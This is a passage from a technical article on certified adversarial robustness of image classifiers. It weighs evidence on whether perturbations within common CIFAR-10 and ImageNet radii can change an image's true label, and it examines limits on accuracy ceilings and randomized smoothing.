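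4. Count everything within one radius of a boundary as lost. Elsewhere, count the share of labels that disagree with the most likely one.

The ceiling is 100% minus the total loss. In the one-pixel task, this gives 80%, the correct limit.

But the formula can also give a ceiling that is too low, so its result is not a proven upper bound. Suppose instead that class A occupies brightnesses from 0 to 0.4, class B from 0.6 to 1, and the radius is 0.09. A threshold at 0.5 is then correct throughout every ball, so robust accuracy is 100%. The formula gives about 96.6%, because its last step measures the share of the spread-out labels near a boundary instead of the share of original images.

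The accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network suggests that the CIFAR-10 figure is also too low. Zhang and Sun intend their limit to hold for every classifier, certified or not, and it falls as the radius grows. At 8/255 it should therefore be below 67.49%, yet the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack at that radius. The attack may have missed some errors, but to explain the gap it must have missed them on more than 6% of all test images. The density estimates are also weak because, with 3,072 values per image and only a few thousand images per class, the estimated overlap depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

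Zhang and Sun also tried counting errors against the labels of neighbouring points instead of the label at the centre of the ball. On CIFAR-10, this reduced their network's certified accuracy from 60.12% to 54.26%. They do not describe people labelling these neighbours, so the drop does not show that people would see another class within 2/255. A follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), studies a weaker requirement that tolerates some errors inside the ball. It finds that class overlap still limits accuracy, but only the overlap within a much smaller ball matters.

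*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion for real datasets, arguing that accuracy and robustness should be achievable together and attributing the loss of accuracy to current training methods. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) explains that this argument rests on measured distances between images of different classes, which were large enough for the usual radii. These measurements are a strong reason to doubt a ceiling as low as 67%, at least when predictions within a ball are judged against the label at its centre.

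They do not rule out label changes inside the balls, though, because they cover only images in the datasets, which do not include altered images like the redrawn MNIST digits.

Robustness can also reduce accuracy when no true label changes. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an artificial task like the one Rowe and colleagues used, with one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones. If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Low certified accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that the balls contain label changes.

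### The evidence at each radius

The L2 evidence on CIFAR-10 is stronger than the original papers suggest. A change of up to 8/255 to each of an image's 3,072 values has an L2 size of at most 1.74. The deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues are therefore within an L2 distance of 1.74 of their originals, compared with 4.7 and 6 in the earlier experiments. The table compares common certified radii with the smallest changes for which there is evidence of a new label.

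| Dataset and certified radius | Smallest change with evidence of a new label | Label changes inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 8/255 | Unsupported for clear images, plausible for ambiguous ones |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | Shown for about 3% of test images, in one small study |
| CIFAR-10, L2 up to 0.5 | at most 1.74 | Unsupported for clear images, plausible for ambiguous ones |
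| CIFAR-10, L2 1.0 | at most 1.74 | Plausible |
| ImageNet, L2 up to 1.0 | about 9, for a minority of answers | Unsupported |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | about 9, for a minority of answers | Plausible only for very small or faint objects |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 16/255, without a human test | Unsupported |

Label changes inside these balls could still occur, even though the evidence doesn't support them. In most of these experiments, researchers attacked a network and then checked what people saw, so they could easily have missed the smallest change that alters the true label.

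### Small objects and small images

Changing each colour value by 0.5 in a square of 22 by 22 pixels, about 1% of an ImageNet picture, gives an L2 size of 19, the same as swapping the goldfinch for a pineapple. Replacing a dog that fills the frame would take a far larger change. Any given L2 radius therefore comes closer to allowing a label change when the object is small.

At the certified radius of 3.0, an attacker could change only 12 pixels by 0.5 in each color channel, too few to replace most objects. But if an object differs from its background by only 0.1 per channel, the attacker could change 300 pixels by that amount, enough to erase a faint shape of about 17 by 17 pixels. Erasing an object changes the picture's correct class only if something else in the picture has its own label, such as the flower under an insect.

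Resolution matters for a similar reason. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 to 224 pixels on each side turns every pixel into 49, so the same visible change becomes seven times larger in L2. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images would then lie within about 12 of their originals, close to the size of 9 at which Gaziv and colleagues first saw a clear effect. An L2 radius of 3.0 on ImageNet corresponds to about 0.43 on CIFAR-10. By this comparison, the CIFAR-10 radius of 1.0 is more than twice as demanding as the ImageNet radius of 3.0.

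An L-infinity bound limits the change to each pixel separately, so a small object is no easier to replace than a large one. Whether a small change can alter the label depends more on how clearly the picture shows its class. CIFAR-10 pictures contain little detail, and Zhang and Sun note that when people relabelled them for the CIFAR-10H dataset, more than a third of the pictures did not receive a single agreed label. If people are already divided between cat and dog, a small change may be enough to change the majority label.

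### Larger certified radii

A certificate of L2 radius 1.74 on CIFAR-10 would cover every L-infinity change of up to 8/255, including those that produced the deceptive images. Certified accuracy at L2 radius 1.0 is already 46.6%, so a moderate improvement would bring certificates into the range where labels are known to change. A certificate would force an error only on an image whose label changes within the certified radius. Label changes are known for 2.8% of test images, so certified accuracy would have to exceed 97.2% to guarantee that at least one of those images is certified. A stronger search for label changes would lower that threshold.

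ImageNet is further from the problem. With 100,000 noisy copies, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8 times its noise level σ. A radius of 9 would require σ of about 2.4, and a radius of 30 would require almost 8, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would leave little of the picture for the classifier to recognise, so certifying such radii would probably require a different method.

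Benchmarks can partly account for label changes without solving the underlying problem. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing images that an attack can make invalid. This raised their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. Applying the same rule to certified accuracy would require searching for label changes around every test image and having people judge the results. Sharif and colleagues instead suggest setting a separate limit on perturbation size for each image, but note that this may also need human judgement if there is no reliable way to set the limit automatically.
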